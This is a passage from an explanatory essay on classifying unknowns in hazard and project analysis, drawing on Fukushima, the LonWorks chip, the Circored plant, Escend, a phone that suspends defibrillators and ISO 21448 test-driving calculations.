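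Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 or more had struck Chile in 1960, Alaska in 1964 and Sumatra in 2004, so this rupture was not unknown to everyone in the strict sense. But most Japanese seismologists did not expect one off Japan's north-eastern coast. On Faulkner and colleagues' reading of Taleb, it was a black swan for those who had never imagined it there or had ruled it out. Haugen and Vinnem's narrower definition would probably exclude it, since specialists already knew of such earthquakes elsewhere. The surprise is relevant to whether a seawall would have worked, but it does not excuse the failure to prepare for any wave over 10 metres, since the 2008 calculation produced one from a much smaller earthquake.

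Once water covered the site, the loss of power was much less surprising. All the alternating-current equipment for Units 1 to 4, and most of the direct-current equipment, stood on the ground floor or in the basement of buildings whose entrances and air inlets were not watertight. The backup generators gave little protection because one flood could disable them all. Engineers knew that seawater ruins switchboards, but TEPCO did not account for this danger because it had not planned for the flood that would cause it.

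Justice Kusano raised a serious objection to this in his opinion on the 2022 ruling. He argued that the smaller earthquake assumed in 2002 would have left the power lines to the plant intact and that the smaller flood would have spared much of the equipment, so the accident would probably not have happened. However, his argument relied partly on two conditions at the plant on the day of the accident that an analyst in 2008 could not have counted on. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, and Unit 3 was drawing power through Unit 2 because of construction work. In 2025, the High Court thought that a wave about 1 metre above the ground could have cut off all power, even with the outside lines working.

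How to classify the wave depends on whose knowledge one considers and on the date.

| Whose knowledge, and when | What they knew about a wave over 10 m | Kind of unknown |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's designers, 1966 | They relied on the highest wave recorded at Onahama | Unknown unknown, if they never asked about a higher one |
| The government's earthquake committee, 2002 | It expected large tsunami earthquakes but had not calculated a wave for the plant | Known unknown |
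| TEPCO's tsunami engineers, spring 2008 | They had the 15.7 m figure and doubts about its source | Known unknown |
| The deputy head of the nuclear division, August 2008 | He had the same figure and had asked for a review | Known unknown |
| The regulator, February 2011 | It had the 2002 assessment but not TEPCO's 15.7 m figure | The figure was an unknown known |
| Most residents, March 2011 | They had probably heard of neither | Unknown known |

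One objection to the deputy head's entry is that, if he did not believe such a wave would come, it was also a black swan for him under Aven's definition, which includes events that people know about but consider too improbable to happen. But TEPCO can't use this to show that the wave was beyond anyone's assumption. Its own consultants had already calculated the wave, and the company acknowledged an open question about it by asking for a review.

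The regulator's ignorance of the 15.7-metre figure was the easiest gap to close. TEPCO had held the figure since spring 2008 and could have sent it without waiting for geologists to find another layer of sand or for anyone to settle the dispute over the 1611 earthquake. It did not send the figure to the regulator until four days before the tsunami.

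## Ontological uncertainty: things missing from the model and things that do not yet exist

The fault off Fukushima and the sand left by the Jogan tsunami were there long before TEPCO's engineers studied them. Other hazards come from products or uses that don't exist when analysts write their list. Writers use the term "ontological uncertainty" in three ways. Only one of them concerns things that don't exist yet, although the name seems to suit that problem because ontology is the study of what exists.

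### Variability and omission

Some writers on modelling use "ontological uncertainty" to mean variability in the world rather than a lack of knowledge. Norton and colleagues describe Walker and colleagues' "nature" dimension as a split between epistemic and ontological uncertainty. In this sense, next year's heaviest rainfall is ontologically uncertain because the weather varies. Most engineers would call that aleatory uncertainty, and they can often describe it with good statistics.

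In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), of the German company Bosch, define ontological uncertainty as complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. Statistics can't describe this kind of uncertainty. The paper is about automated driving, where designers can't specify in advance everything a car will meet.

Their example is a universe with only two planets, both perfectly uniform. An observer can use Newton's laws to calculate where the planets will be at any later time. Alternatively, she can record their positions many times and work out how often each planet appears in a given region. She then faces three kinds of uncertainty:

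- Aleatory: if she uses only the recorded frequencies, a planet's position at a particular moment is random.
- Epistemic: the planets turn out to be lumpy, so her calculated orbits are slightly wrong, or she has too few observations to know the frequencies exactly. She can reduce this uncertainty by mapping the planets' mass or observing for longer.
- Ontological: a third planet, which she has left out of both models, pulls the other two off course. She has to rebuild the models to include it.

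Gansch and Adee's rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. They admit that the boundary is blurred, and suggest that the observer's surprise at new behaviour helps to tell the two apart.

The boundary can be blurred, as the history of astronomy shows. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet must be. Mercury also strayed, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet near the Sun, but nobody confirmed one. Other astronomers wondered whether the Sun was slightly flattened, which would have been a matter of accuracy. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers had known for decades that their model of Mercury's path was wrong, but the rule of thumb was hard to apply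 because they did not know whether they had omitted a planet, misjudged the Sun's shape or used the wrong law of gravity.

Gansch and Adee also equate ontological uncertainty with unknown unknowns. The two are the same only until someone suspects that the model is missing something. Neptune was missing from the astronomers' model in 1845, but Le Verrier was already looking for it, so for him it was a known unknown.

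### Truth, meaning and existence

In *Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, Lane and Maxfield (2005) write about people who develop new technologies. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty and illustrate them with LonWorks, a technology that lets devices such as light switches and thermostats control one another directly. The Silicon Valley company Echelon launched it in December 1990.

Truth uncertainty is about whether a proposition is true. Before the launch, for example, nobody knew whether Echelon's partners could sell the chip for less than $10.

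Semantic uncertainty is uncertainty about what a proposition means. For example, Echelon decided to tell everyone that LonWorks was a standard. Industry committees thought of a standard as something they had agreed on and written down, whereas Echelon's managers had come to believe that a technology is a standard if enough companies think it is.

Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about what kinds of entities exist in a person's world. For Echelon, this meant asking which products would contain the chip, who would make and buy them, and what the products would do once connected. Lane and Maxfield say most economists study only truth uncertainty, although semantic and especially ontological uncertainty are critical for understanding how innovators behave.

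In *Ontological uncertainty and semantic uncertainty in global network organizations*, Fox (2008) uses "ontological uncertainty" to describe people who work together but have different ideas of what entities exist and how those entities interact. These people can discuss their differences, whereas Echelon's managers had nobody to ask about products that no one had designed.

### How LonWorks found its uses

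Lane and Maxfield's *Building a New Market System* follows Echelon from its business plan of November 1988. The founders thought their chip could handle any problem that involved switching something on or off or adjusting its level. They named eleven areas where people might use it, including homes, aircraft and farming, but deliberately didn't try to foresee every use engineers might invent.

| What the founders expected in 1988 | What happened |
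|---|---|
| Revenue of more than $1 billion by 1995 | Revenue of about $20 million in 1995 |
| One chip design that would suit every kind of control | A review in 1989 led to a complete redesign |
| Cars would make up a quarter of the market | By 1992 carmakers had settled on a rival technology |
| Early products from about six important partners in the main industries | One of the earliest uses, in 1991, was measuring and billing drinks in Las Vegas casino hotels |

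One plan from the 1989 review was for smart office furniture. An Echelon employee developed the idea in conversations with a lock manufacturer, which decided against using LonWorks itself. Power outlets in the furniture would turn off the lights when people left their desks, and a network would manage the locks on drawers and filing cabinets. In 1990 the leading office furniture company agreed to pay $3.4 million for the design work, but cancelled the project in February 1991. Echelon's managers concluded that developing whole systems left them too dependent on partners, and went back to supplying technology for other companies' products. More than two years after the business plan, Echelon was still working out who its customers were and what its job was.

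The uses also depended on one another. A manufacturer had little reason to put the chip in its thermostat unless other manufacturers put it in switches and sensors that the thermostat could work with. By the end of LonWorks' first decade, companies had released more than 5,000 products containing it. For several years, Echelon's largest customer by volume made vacuum pumps for semiconductor factories.

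Some of Echelon's surprises were simply unknown knowns, things that people in the relevant industries could have told it earlier. In 1989 it learned that controlling heating and ventilation seemed to need more memory than its chip had, and that the chip used too much power for home security systems. Echelon hired nobody with a background in the control industry until autumn 1994. The case is also a single company's history, and Maxfield sat on its board, which gave the researchers unusual access but means he was not fully independent. It shows that a technology's developers may have to discover its users as well as its uses, but not how often this happens.

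### Why nobody could write the list

A decade earlier, *Foresight, Complexity, and Strategy* (Lane and Maxfield, 1995) had argued that some relationships between firms create sources of value that nobody can foresee, giving the example of a computer company that entered the telephone business. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the broader claim that nobody can list all the uses of even an ordinary object. His favourite example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, tied to a stick, spear fish. The argument can also be applied to hazards.

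1. Some hazards depend on how people use a product and what they use it with. A complete hazard list would therefore need a complete list of uses.
2. The uses of an object depend on people's purposes and on the other objects around. A screwdriver is a fishing spear only for someone who wants fish and has a stick.
3. New objects and uses make further ones possible. Kauffman gives a biological example: once fish had evolved swim bladders, a worm could evolve to live in them.
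4. No rule generates all the uses one after another, in the way that adding 1 generates the whole numbers.
5. Analysts can't spread probability over a set of outcomes unless they know what the outcomes are.

It would follow that analysts cannot list every hazard of a new product in advance or assign probabilities to all of them. Lane and Maxfield support the third premise with a point from their 2004 working paper, which Microsoft's *Ontological Uncertainty and Innovation* quotes. When people try to resolve ontological uncertainty, they uncover more entities and relationships that they then have to interpret. The furniture project, for example, grew out of a conversation about locks.

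### Is the space of possibilities fixed?

A critic can dispute the fourth premise by arguing that the laws of physics may already determine which objects and uses are possible, and that people don't know which ones will appear. Ontological uncertainty would then be epistemic uncertainty about a very large but fixed set. Gansch and Adee mention a hypothetical demon, imagined by the mathematician Laplace, that knows the entire present state of the universe and can calculate its future. The demon would not need the concept of ontological uncertainty, but Gansch and Adee think there are practical and theoretical limits to such prediction.

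The critic can even offer a rule that generates the list. Write down every string of 200 characters that uses only the 26 letters and the space. There are

27²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸⁶

of them, and any hazard that someone can describe in English within that length is on the list. This is a good answer to the claim that no rule could ever generate the descriptions. Kauffman needs more than the observation that uses have no natural order, because alphabetical order will do.

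But the list is no help to an analyst, because nearly all of it is gibberish and the rule doesn't pick out the sentences that describe real hazards. The sentences can also change meaning. A reader in 1960 would have been puzzled by "the phone in his pocket stopped his heart device from working", because "phone" then meant a desk telephone. Semantic uncertainty thus makes it harder to describe future objects in today's words.

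Whether to call this uncertainty epistemic is partly a matter of definition. It is a lack of knowledge, but it fails Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, because in 1988 Echelon's engineers had no way to study products that nobody had made. Ten years or so later they could have started testing. With 5,000 products, there were

5,000 × 4,999 / 2 ≈ 12.5 million

pairs to examine. That is a huge task, but each pair was there to be tested. A practical analyst can therefore leave the argument about the demon to philosophers and still distinguish things missing from her model from things missing from the world.

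### Covering the future with coarse descriptions

The critic's other objection, which matters more in practice, is that a list doesn't have to name every future object if its entries are broad enough. Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, makes the related point that people can discuss knowledge nobody could be expected to have as a class, without claiming to know what is in it.

Gansch and Adee do this in a simple model of a car's camera. The software can recognise only cars and pedestrians, so they add a third category, "unknown", for everything else. They assume, purely for illustration, that 60% of the objects on the road are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown. The camera reports nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. (The figures for unknown objects add up to 90%, so one of them may be a misprint.) As a share of all objects, the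 camera then misses

0.9 × 0.045 ≈ 0.04

that are cars or pedestrians, and

0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

that are unknown. Unknown objects account for most of the misses, which would be a good reason for the designers to find out what else is on the road. But if they had assumed that 1% of objects were unknown, the second figure would have been only 0.007, and they might have ignored the problem. Engineers could replace the guess by counting what test cars meet. A count from 2015 would still have included no rental e-scooters, which spread through cities a few years later.

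Broad categories can also be wrong. Echelon's founders said that their chip would handle any on-off or level control, but within months their own staff doubted that a single design could do so. This category meant the founders didn't have to name each use, but it also obscured the differences between heating systems and burglar alarms.

### A phone and a defibrillator

A case from 2021 is a fairer test because the hazard arose only when two products came together. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart if its rhythm becomes dangerous. Its designers included a magnetic switch so that a doctor can suspend the shocks, for example during surgery, by holding a magnet over the patient's chest. In October 2020 Apple began selling the iPhone 12, which has a ring of magnets that holds it against a charger. A few months later, cardiologists in Detroit reported that holding one of these phones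 over a patient's defibrillator made the device suspend treatment.

Kauffman's side can point out that someone who designed a defibrillator in 1990 could not have listed this phone, because neither the product nor its method of charging existed. The critic can answer that the designer did not need to list it. Manufacturers already warned patients to keep magnets away from these devices, and in 2008 doctors in Boston reported that the magnets in headphones could interfere with the implants. The entry "strong magnet close to the chest" covers the headphones, the phone and any later product that brings such a magnet near the implant.

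The critic is right about the entry, but a hazard analysis also needs some idea of how often the hazard will occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient needs a shock once in 20 years on average, and that a stray magnet suspends the treatment for one hour a year. The yearly chance that the patient needs a shock during that hour is about

0.05 × 1/8,760 ≈ 0.000006

If the patient instead carries a phone in a breast pocket for 8 hours a day, and it suspends the treatment the whole time, the chance is

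0.05 × 8/24 ≈ 0.017

or about 2,900 times higher. Real phones would do less harm than this, because the magnets have to be close to the right spot. Even so, an analyst who had listed the hazard correctly in 1990 could have dismissed it as negligible. She would have been right about the products of her day, and nothing in her data could have told her that people would one day carry magnets in their pockets.

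Doctors could act on the coarse entry because it described a known mechanism, even without naming the source. Apple could advise people to keep the phone at least 6 inches (15 cm) from the implant, and twice as far while charging wirelessly. The same kind of advice will work for magnets in products that nobody has invented yet. But the defibrillator is a favourable case for the critic, since its designers had built the magnetic switch. In the 1930s, an entry for "harm to the atmosphere" would have covered the damage from CFCs in name, but because nobody knew the mechanism, it would have given no one a reason to keep the gases out of spray cans.

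## Unforeseeable uncertainty in projects: learning or parallel trials

Echelon did not know who would buy its chip, so it redesigned the chip, gave up the smart furniture and kept looking for customers. Project management researchers ask when a company should change its plan like this and when it should do something else. They define unforeseeable uncertainty as the inability to recognise which variables matter to a project and how they interact. Engineers had long called the results unk-unks.

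### A risk list that missed most of the problems

In the late 1990s the American company Cleveland Cliffs and the German company Lurgi Metallurgie built a plant in Trinidad to turn iron ore into briquettes. The process, called Circored, used hydrogen at 650 degrees, and Lurgi had tried it only in a laboratory-scale prototype. The partners listed the risks in detail, with a response to each.

The first phase of the start-up went well in February 1999. *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes how one problem then followed another, and hardly any of them were on the lists. Dust circulated where it should not have, and material stuck to the pipe walls (Loch, Solt and Bailey, 2006, *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture*). For each repair, the engineers spent days cooling the plant and removing the explosive hydrogen.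 The project manager kept telling the board that the latest repair would work, and the project got new leaders in spring 2000. The plant finally ran successfully in March 2001.

De Meyer and colleagues think even a careful risk list can do harm in a novel project, because the team comes to believe that it has dealt with every risk, and the board then treats each surprise as a sign of incompetence.

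### When information is inadequate

Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, give a formal account of what such a team lacks. Let ω be the state of the world when the project starts, including everything that could influence it, and let A be the actions the team takes. Together they produce a new state ω′, and the payoff Π depends on that state and on the actions:

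ω′ = M(ω, A)

payoff = Π(ω′, A)

M stands for the real causes and effects. The team doesn't know ω exactly, so it sorts the possible states into events that it can tell apart. This is good enough if the differences it ignores don't matter, meaning that any two states ω₁ and ω₂ in the same event give the same payoff whatever the team does:

Π(ω₁, A) = Π(ω₂, A)

The Circored team in effect grouped states in which material sticks to the pipes and states in which it doesn't into one event, although their payoffs were very different. A project team also needs an adequate model of causes and effects, meaning that the results the model allows must include whatever the team's actions really lead to.

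In Loch and colleagues' simpler account, if N variables affect a project and the team is aware of only n of them, the team unknowingly treats the others as fixed. For example, engineers who have never thought about material sticking to the pipes design the plant as if it never will.

Pich and colleagues give two reasons why information can be inadequate. One is "ambiguity", by which they mean being unaware of some variable or causal link (Stirling uses the word differently). The other is "complexity", where so many things interact that nobody can work out what an action will do, even if they know every variable.

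### Plan, learn or run several attempts

**Instructionism**, also spelled "instructionalism", means deciding in advance what to do, including what to do if certain things happen. An earth-moving company at Ladera Ranch in California could in theory write a plan for every combination of soil type and moisture. But if there were 9 combinations at each of 20 places, it would need

9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

plans, because digging in one place affects the others. The team therefore meets every week and replans. Pich and colleagues still count this as instructionism, since the team keeps the same model of the world and merely puts off some of the calculation.

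**Learning** means revising the model itself when the team notices something it can't explain with the current one, then making a new plan, perhaps with a new goal. Pich and colleagues give the example of discovering prehistoric ruins or a rare species at Ladera Ranch, which they call truly unforeseen. That description seems too strong, because an archaeologist or a botanist might have warned the company, which would make the discovery an unknown known. Learning requires contracts that allow changes, and managers who judge a team on how well it solves problems and not only on whether it meets the original targets.

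**Selectionism** means making several independent attempts and keeping the best. In the early 1990s, for example, Japanese electronics companies launched many products to see which would sell. With m attempts, the payoff before costs is that of the best one:

max(Π₁, Π₂, …, Πₘ)

Pich and colleagues argue that no other fundamental strategies exist, because three billion years of evolution have produced the same three and no others. The comparison makes the list plausible but doesn't prove it complete, since people have options with no counterpart in evolution, such as abandoning a project before it starts.

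### What delay and extra attempts cost

Pich and colleagues say that a single adaptive effort may be better if parallel attempts are expensive or the result isn't urgent, and that parallel attempts may be better if the result is urgent and learning is slow or difficult. They give no precise rule, but an invented example shows how the choice can change.

A company needs a new coating for its pipes. One attempt takes four months and costs c, and each month of delay costs d. A first attempt works with probability 0.5. If it fails, the team learns something, so a second attempt works with probability 0.7 and a third with probability 0.8. The chance that at least one of the three works is

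1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.97

Five independent teams working at the same time can't learn from one another's failures, so each has a probability of 0.5. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

The two strategies are equally likely to work, and only their costs differ. The learning team stops as soon as it succeeds, so it needs on average 1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 1.65 attempts, or 6.6 months. The expected costs are

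learning: 1.65c + 6.6d

five parallel attempts: 5c + 4d

The parallel attempts are cheaper if a month of delay costs more than about 1.3 times as much as an attempt.

| Cost of one attempt | Cost of a month's delay | Learning | Five parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £0.5 million | **£4.95 million** | £7 million |
| £1 million | £2 million | £14.85 million | **£13 million** |
| £3 million | £2 million | **£18.15 million** | £23 million |

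The calculation for five teams assumes that their failures are independent. Like the two pumps of a new design, the attempts may share an unnoticed flaw. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that all the teams share a false assumption that would make them fail, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 0.8, however many teams the company adds. A single team might discover the false assumption after its first failure.

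### Complexity and the quality of tests

Besides cost, the better strategy depends on complexity and on what a company can find out before it has to choose. Sommer and Loch (2004) analyse these two factors in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*. According to a summary by Loch and colleagues, learning has the greater potential when unforeseeable uncertainty is high and complexity is low. Parallel attempts do better when complexity is high but the team knows the relevant variables.

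A learning team usually improves what it already has. In a complex project, it can reach a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a very different design would be much better. Several teams that start from different designs are less likely to all get stuck with poor ones.

When complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty are both high, parallel trials are best only if a company can keep them all going until the effects of the hidden variables have appeared. Loch and colleagues describe a start-up that makes chemicals for treating industrial sewage. Temperature, humidity, the container and differences between customers' plants all affect how well its products work, and the start-up doesn't know every factor. It tests several formulas before launching one, but some products still fail.

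Suppose, with invented figures, that such a company has three formulas and that each has an independent chance of 0.5 of working in customers' plants. If it tries all three there before choosing, it has a working formula with probability

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88

But if all three pass the laboratory test equally well and it has to choose on that basis, its chance of success is still 0.5, the same as with one attempt, even though it has paid for three.

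This also explains an apparent disagreement with De Meyer and colleagues, who advise teams to do some learning first and run fewer parallel attempts when ambiguity and complexity combine, because neglected variables can make even decisions about known variables irrelevant. That is good advice if the company has to choose early, while Sommer and Loch's result applies when it can wait.

### Start-ups in Shanghai

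*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) tested these predictions on 58 start-ups. An earlier version of the study covered 65 companies in Shanghai, which each filled in a ten-page questionnaire and then gave a two-hour interview. The researchers measured how much unforeseeable uncertainty and complexity each company had faced, how much it had used planning, learning and selectionism, and how successful it had been.

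The results broadly matched the theory. Risk planning was sufficient when uncertainty and complexity were both low, and learning had the greatest potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When both were high, selectionism was preferable, provided the company could delay its choice until it had seen how each attempt performed in the market.

This is better evidence than a few selected stories, but the researchers measured everything after the event. A founder whose company did well may remember a lucky change of direction as deliberate learning, and may misremember how much was foreseeable at the start. The study supports a link between strategy and success, but it doesn't show that a start-up would have done better by switching strategies.

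### How Escend rated its own problems

A manager has to choose a strategy before any surprises occur. Loch and colleagues propose dividing the project into parts and rating how much the team knows about each. They tried this at Escend Technologies, a Silicon Valley company whose software connected makers of electronic components with the outside firms that sold them. By mid-2003 Escend had spent $16 million of its investors' money and wanted $6 million more. Elaine Bailey, a partner at one of the investment firms, took over as chief executive and had three weeks to recommend whether to continue.

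She and her co-authors rated ten problem areas:

| Rating | Problem areas |
|---|---|
| High potential for unk-unks | Whether customers needed the product; whether the industry was ready for it |
| Foreseeable, with possible unk-unks | Gaps in what the software could do |
| Foreseeable | Top managers; sales team; number of staff; scattered offices; software developers |
| Ordinary variation | Monthly spending |
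| No problem | Customer support |

Bailey used targets and deadlines to handle the foreseeable problems, and dismissed 25 of the 30 employees. For the areas likely to contain unk-unks, she interviewed customers, analysts and managers of other start-ups without knowing what she would find. Over the next year she learned that the components market was quickly becoming global, so the software had to handle several languages and currencies. Manufacturers were also moving from independent sales firms to distributors, which required more new functions. Loch and colleagues report that unk-unks turned up only in the three areas where the ratings had allowed for them.

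The ratings could not be used to identify a specific surprise in advance, but they were more useful than a single entry for "other hazards" because they helped Bailey decide where to spend her time. However, the test conditions favoured the method. Bailey ran the company, represented an investor and co-wrote the paper, and she searched hardest in the areas she had already picked out. A planned merger collapsed because the other company's investors wanted to get out, a cause that is hard to place in any of the ten areas. Escend was also four years old, so its managers had more information than a team starting a project would. Loch and colleagues say that one case can't establish how well the method works elsewhere.

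### What makes surprises more likely

In 2014, Ramasesh and Browning, in *A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management*, proposed a set of factors that raise the likelihood of unk-unks. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, lists six:

- Complexity: the project has many different parts that affect one another.
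- Complicatedness: the people involved find the project hard to understand. This depends on them, so the same system can be complicated for a newcomer and not for a veteran.
- Dynamism: the project or its surroundings change quickly.
- Equivocality: people receive imprecise information.
- Mindlessness: people rely too much on past experience, miss weak signals or ignore unwelcome facts.
- Project pathologies: the organisation hides problems, for example by punishing people who bring bad news.

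Browning checks each factor against six parts of a project (the intended result, the work, the people, the tools, the goals and the surroundings), which gives 36 combinations to examine. The work on Circored was high in complicatedness because nobody had run such a plant before. Mindlessness and pathologies fit the Nimrod safety case better, because the people who prepared it took 30 years of flying as evidence of safety and BAE kept quiet about the unfinished analysis.

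A reader of Browning's article objected that none of this detects anything and only raises awareness. Browning replied that people could have known about many unk-unks if they had examined the right things earlier. The reader is right that a high score doesn't reveal the hazard, but it can help a manager with limited time decide where to look. Ramasesh and Browning present the links as propositions supported by theory, cases and experience, so a manager shouldn't treat the scores as probabilities.

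### When nobody can afford a failed attempt

Selectionism counts only the best attempt, which makes sense if a failure costs no more than the money spent on it. Suppose a company builds five chemical plants to different designs, and each has a 1% chance of exploding during the trial. The chance of at least one explosion is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

If one plant exploded, the company could still keep the best of the remaining designs, but people living nearby would be dead. Each extra attempt improves the best result but also adds to the danger. The comparison with evolution also fails here, because a species that produces many varied offspring can survive even if most of them die, whereas a safety regulator has to protect the neighbours of every plant.

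Learning also depends on surviving the surprise. The Circored engineers could learn because the faults stopped production without igniting the hydrogen. They also recognised the faults as problems, whereas Challenger's engineers had got used to the O-ring damage.

If learning and parallel trials are both too expensive, De Meyer and colleagues recommend getting the project right the first time, with comprehensive planning and some spare margin in the design. Their example is the Boeing 777, whose first prototype Boeing later sold as a commercial aircraft. But they consider planning inadequate for unk-unks. They also discuss aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, where staff watch for small deviations and contain them quickly. This works once staff know how the system should behave, but De Meyer and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem for a new project, which has no steady state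 to maintain.

Engineers can sometimes try several designs on a test rig, where failure is harmless, and keep the best. This works only if the test reveals the hidden variable. Small tests could not show that natural gas explodes in the open air, and Lurgi's laboratory prototype did not reveal how material would flow in a full-sized plant. The Farnborough tank test revealed the hidden variable because the engineers used a whole Comet, and nobody was on board when the cabin burst. A company cannot run such a test for a hazard that depends on products nobody has made yet, such as the phone that switched off a defibrillator.

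## Which unknowns a hazard analysis can reduce, and how to estimate the rest

Different unknowns need different methods. Engineers could have tested the Comet's cabin properly in advance, but they could not have tested a defibrillator's response to a phone that did not yet exist.

### Five classes of unknown

The table sorts unknowns into five classes by what would reduce them. The classes are this reference's own synthesis. They build on Aven's three types of black swan by adding gaps that analysts already know about and separating facts nobody has discovered from things that do not yet exist.

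| Class and example | What reduces it | Evidence of progress | Where reduction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gaps: how water gets into the basement of the riverside plant | Study | Estimates narrow, and new measurements agree with them | The answer costs more than it is worth, or the facts keep changing |
| Facts known to others: the clay that the well driller had hit | Wider consultation | Each extra person consulted adds fewer new hazards | People keep quiet, or the analysts don't know whom to ask |
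| Possibilities dismissed as negligible: the poison that analysts ruled out | Tests of the assumptions behind the dismissal | An assumption survives a test that it could have failed | There are too many dismissed possibilities to test |
| Existing facts known to nobody: the link between asbestos and mesothelioma in 1906 | Experiments that could contradict the model | Demanding tests under new conditions produce fewer surprises | Nobody can try every condition |
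| Things that do not yet exist: the phone that switches off a defibrillator, as seen from 1990 | Monitoring after release | The time between a first incident and a remedy gets shorter | Monitoring can't start until the thing exists, so someone may be hurt first |

A team can list its known gaps and, if it keeps good records, the possibilities it has dismissed. It can't list its unknowns in the other three classes because it isn't aware of them. It can still decide how many outsiders to consult, which experiments to run and how closely to watch a product after release.

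Leong and colleagues observe that project teams rarely keep good track of known uncertainties over a system's life. An uncertainty can also become more important with time, since a system that looks simple during design may become hard to predict once it interacts with other systems. Each known uncertainty therefore needs an owner and a review date.

When a team dismisses a possibility, it needs to record a reason that someone could test, not just the word "negligible". For example, if analysts ruled out a poison because the liquid would never get warm enough for it to form, a colleague could measure the liquid's temperature.

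Some unknowns belong to two classes. Before 1960, for example, open-air gas explosions were both unknown to everyone and dismissed. Small tests had not revealed them, so experimenters looking for facts that nobody knows should go well beyond the sizes, durations and combinations that others have tried.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

An automated car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. For example, its emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It defines this kind of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance is inadequate.

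The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour, such as braking for a sign.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developers** | Area 1: a familiar sign that the camera handles correctly | Area 2: a familiar sign that makes the car brake |
| **Unknown to the developers** | Area 4: a sign they have never considered, which the camera would handle correctly | Area 3: a sign they have never considered, which would make the car brake |

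The developers first specify the function and ask what harm it could do. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so they look for conditions that could trigger such braking and change the design where necessary. They then test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by varying the conditions systematically or at random, or by driving a fleet of test cars for a long time.

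Suppose a test car brakes for a sign that nobody had considered. Under the 2019 version of the standard, this scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If the developers then improve the camera software, or restrict the function to roads without such signs, the scenario moves to area 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, describes the same move from unknown to known.

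Shrinking area 3 does not necessarily reduce the risk much. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, regardless of how often they occur or how much harm they do. Suppose area 3 contains 100 scenarios. Ninety of them each occur once in 100 million kilometres, and the other ten each occur once in a million. Together they cause

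90 / 100,000,000 + 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000109

hazardous events per kilometre. If the developers find and fix the 90 rare ones, area 3 shrinks by 90%, but the rate of hazardous events falls by only 8%. Ordinary test driving tends to find the frequent scenarios first, so this is mainly a danger for teams that search by imagination or simulation.

The 2022 edition therefore asks developers to show, with enough confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to generate test scenarios. It doesn't give figures for how many such scenarios may remain or how probable they may be.

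The four areas don't correspond neatly to the five classes. Area 3 contains both scenarios that people outside the company know about and scenarios that nobody knows about, but consultation would reveal only the first kind. If the developers know about a scenario but have wrongly dismissed it as harmless, they would put it in area 1, where nobody is looking for hazards.

New things can change the areas after the car goes on sale. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that a system's operating conditions can shift over time and produce situations that its designers never considered. ISO (2022) lists a new clause on the period after customers start to use a function as one of the main changes from the 2019 version. Manufacturers have to plan their monitoring before release, and may have to reassess the risk if the traffic rules or the surroundings change. A monitoring system can record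 emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers. Reichenbächer and Hipp, who work for Mercedes-Benz, and their co-author Bringmann argue that manufacturers can collect such data only in their customers' cars.

### How far test cars have to drive

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how an annex to the standard turns acceptable risk into a driving distance. The example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. Let M be the distance that all vehicles cover in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions. The average distance between collisions is then

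B = M / A

The system may brake needlessly at most once in this distance. This limit is strict because most needless braking would not lead to a collision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that vehicles cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, so that B is 2 million kilometres. The annex assumes that needless braking occurs independently and at a constant rate. If the system were only just at the limit, the chance of driving d kilometres without a single case would be e^(−d/B). To bring this chance down to 5%, the test cars have to cover

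d = B × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 2 million = 6 million km

without braking needlessly once. For fatal accidents the distance is much longer. If human drivers have one in 200 million kilometres, the same calculation requires 600 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues consider distances derived in this way unfeasible for more highly automated cars.

They also reviewed proposals for reducing the amount of test driving and found important gaps or other substantial weaknesses in every one. None could fully replace tests on real roads. This finding is more convincing because the car-parts supplier Continental, which funded the research, would presumably save money if shorter tests were enough.

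These tests are useful for dealing with unknowns because developers have to name the hazardous behaviour but not its causes. For example, the developers count needless braking whether the camera misread a sign, a shadow or an object that nobody has thought of.

### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee sort the ways of dealing with uncertainty into four groups, adapting an older scheme for faults in computer systems:

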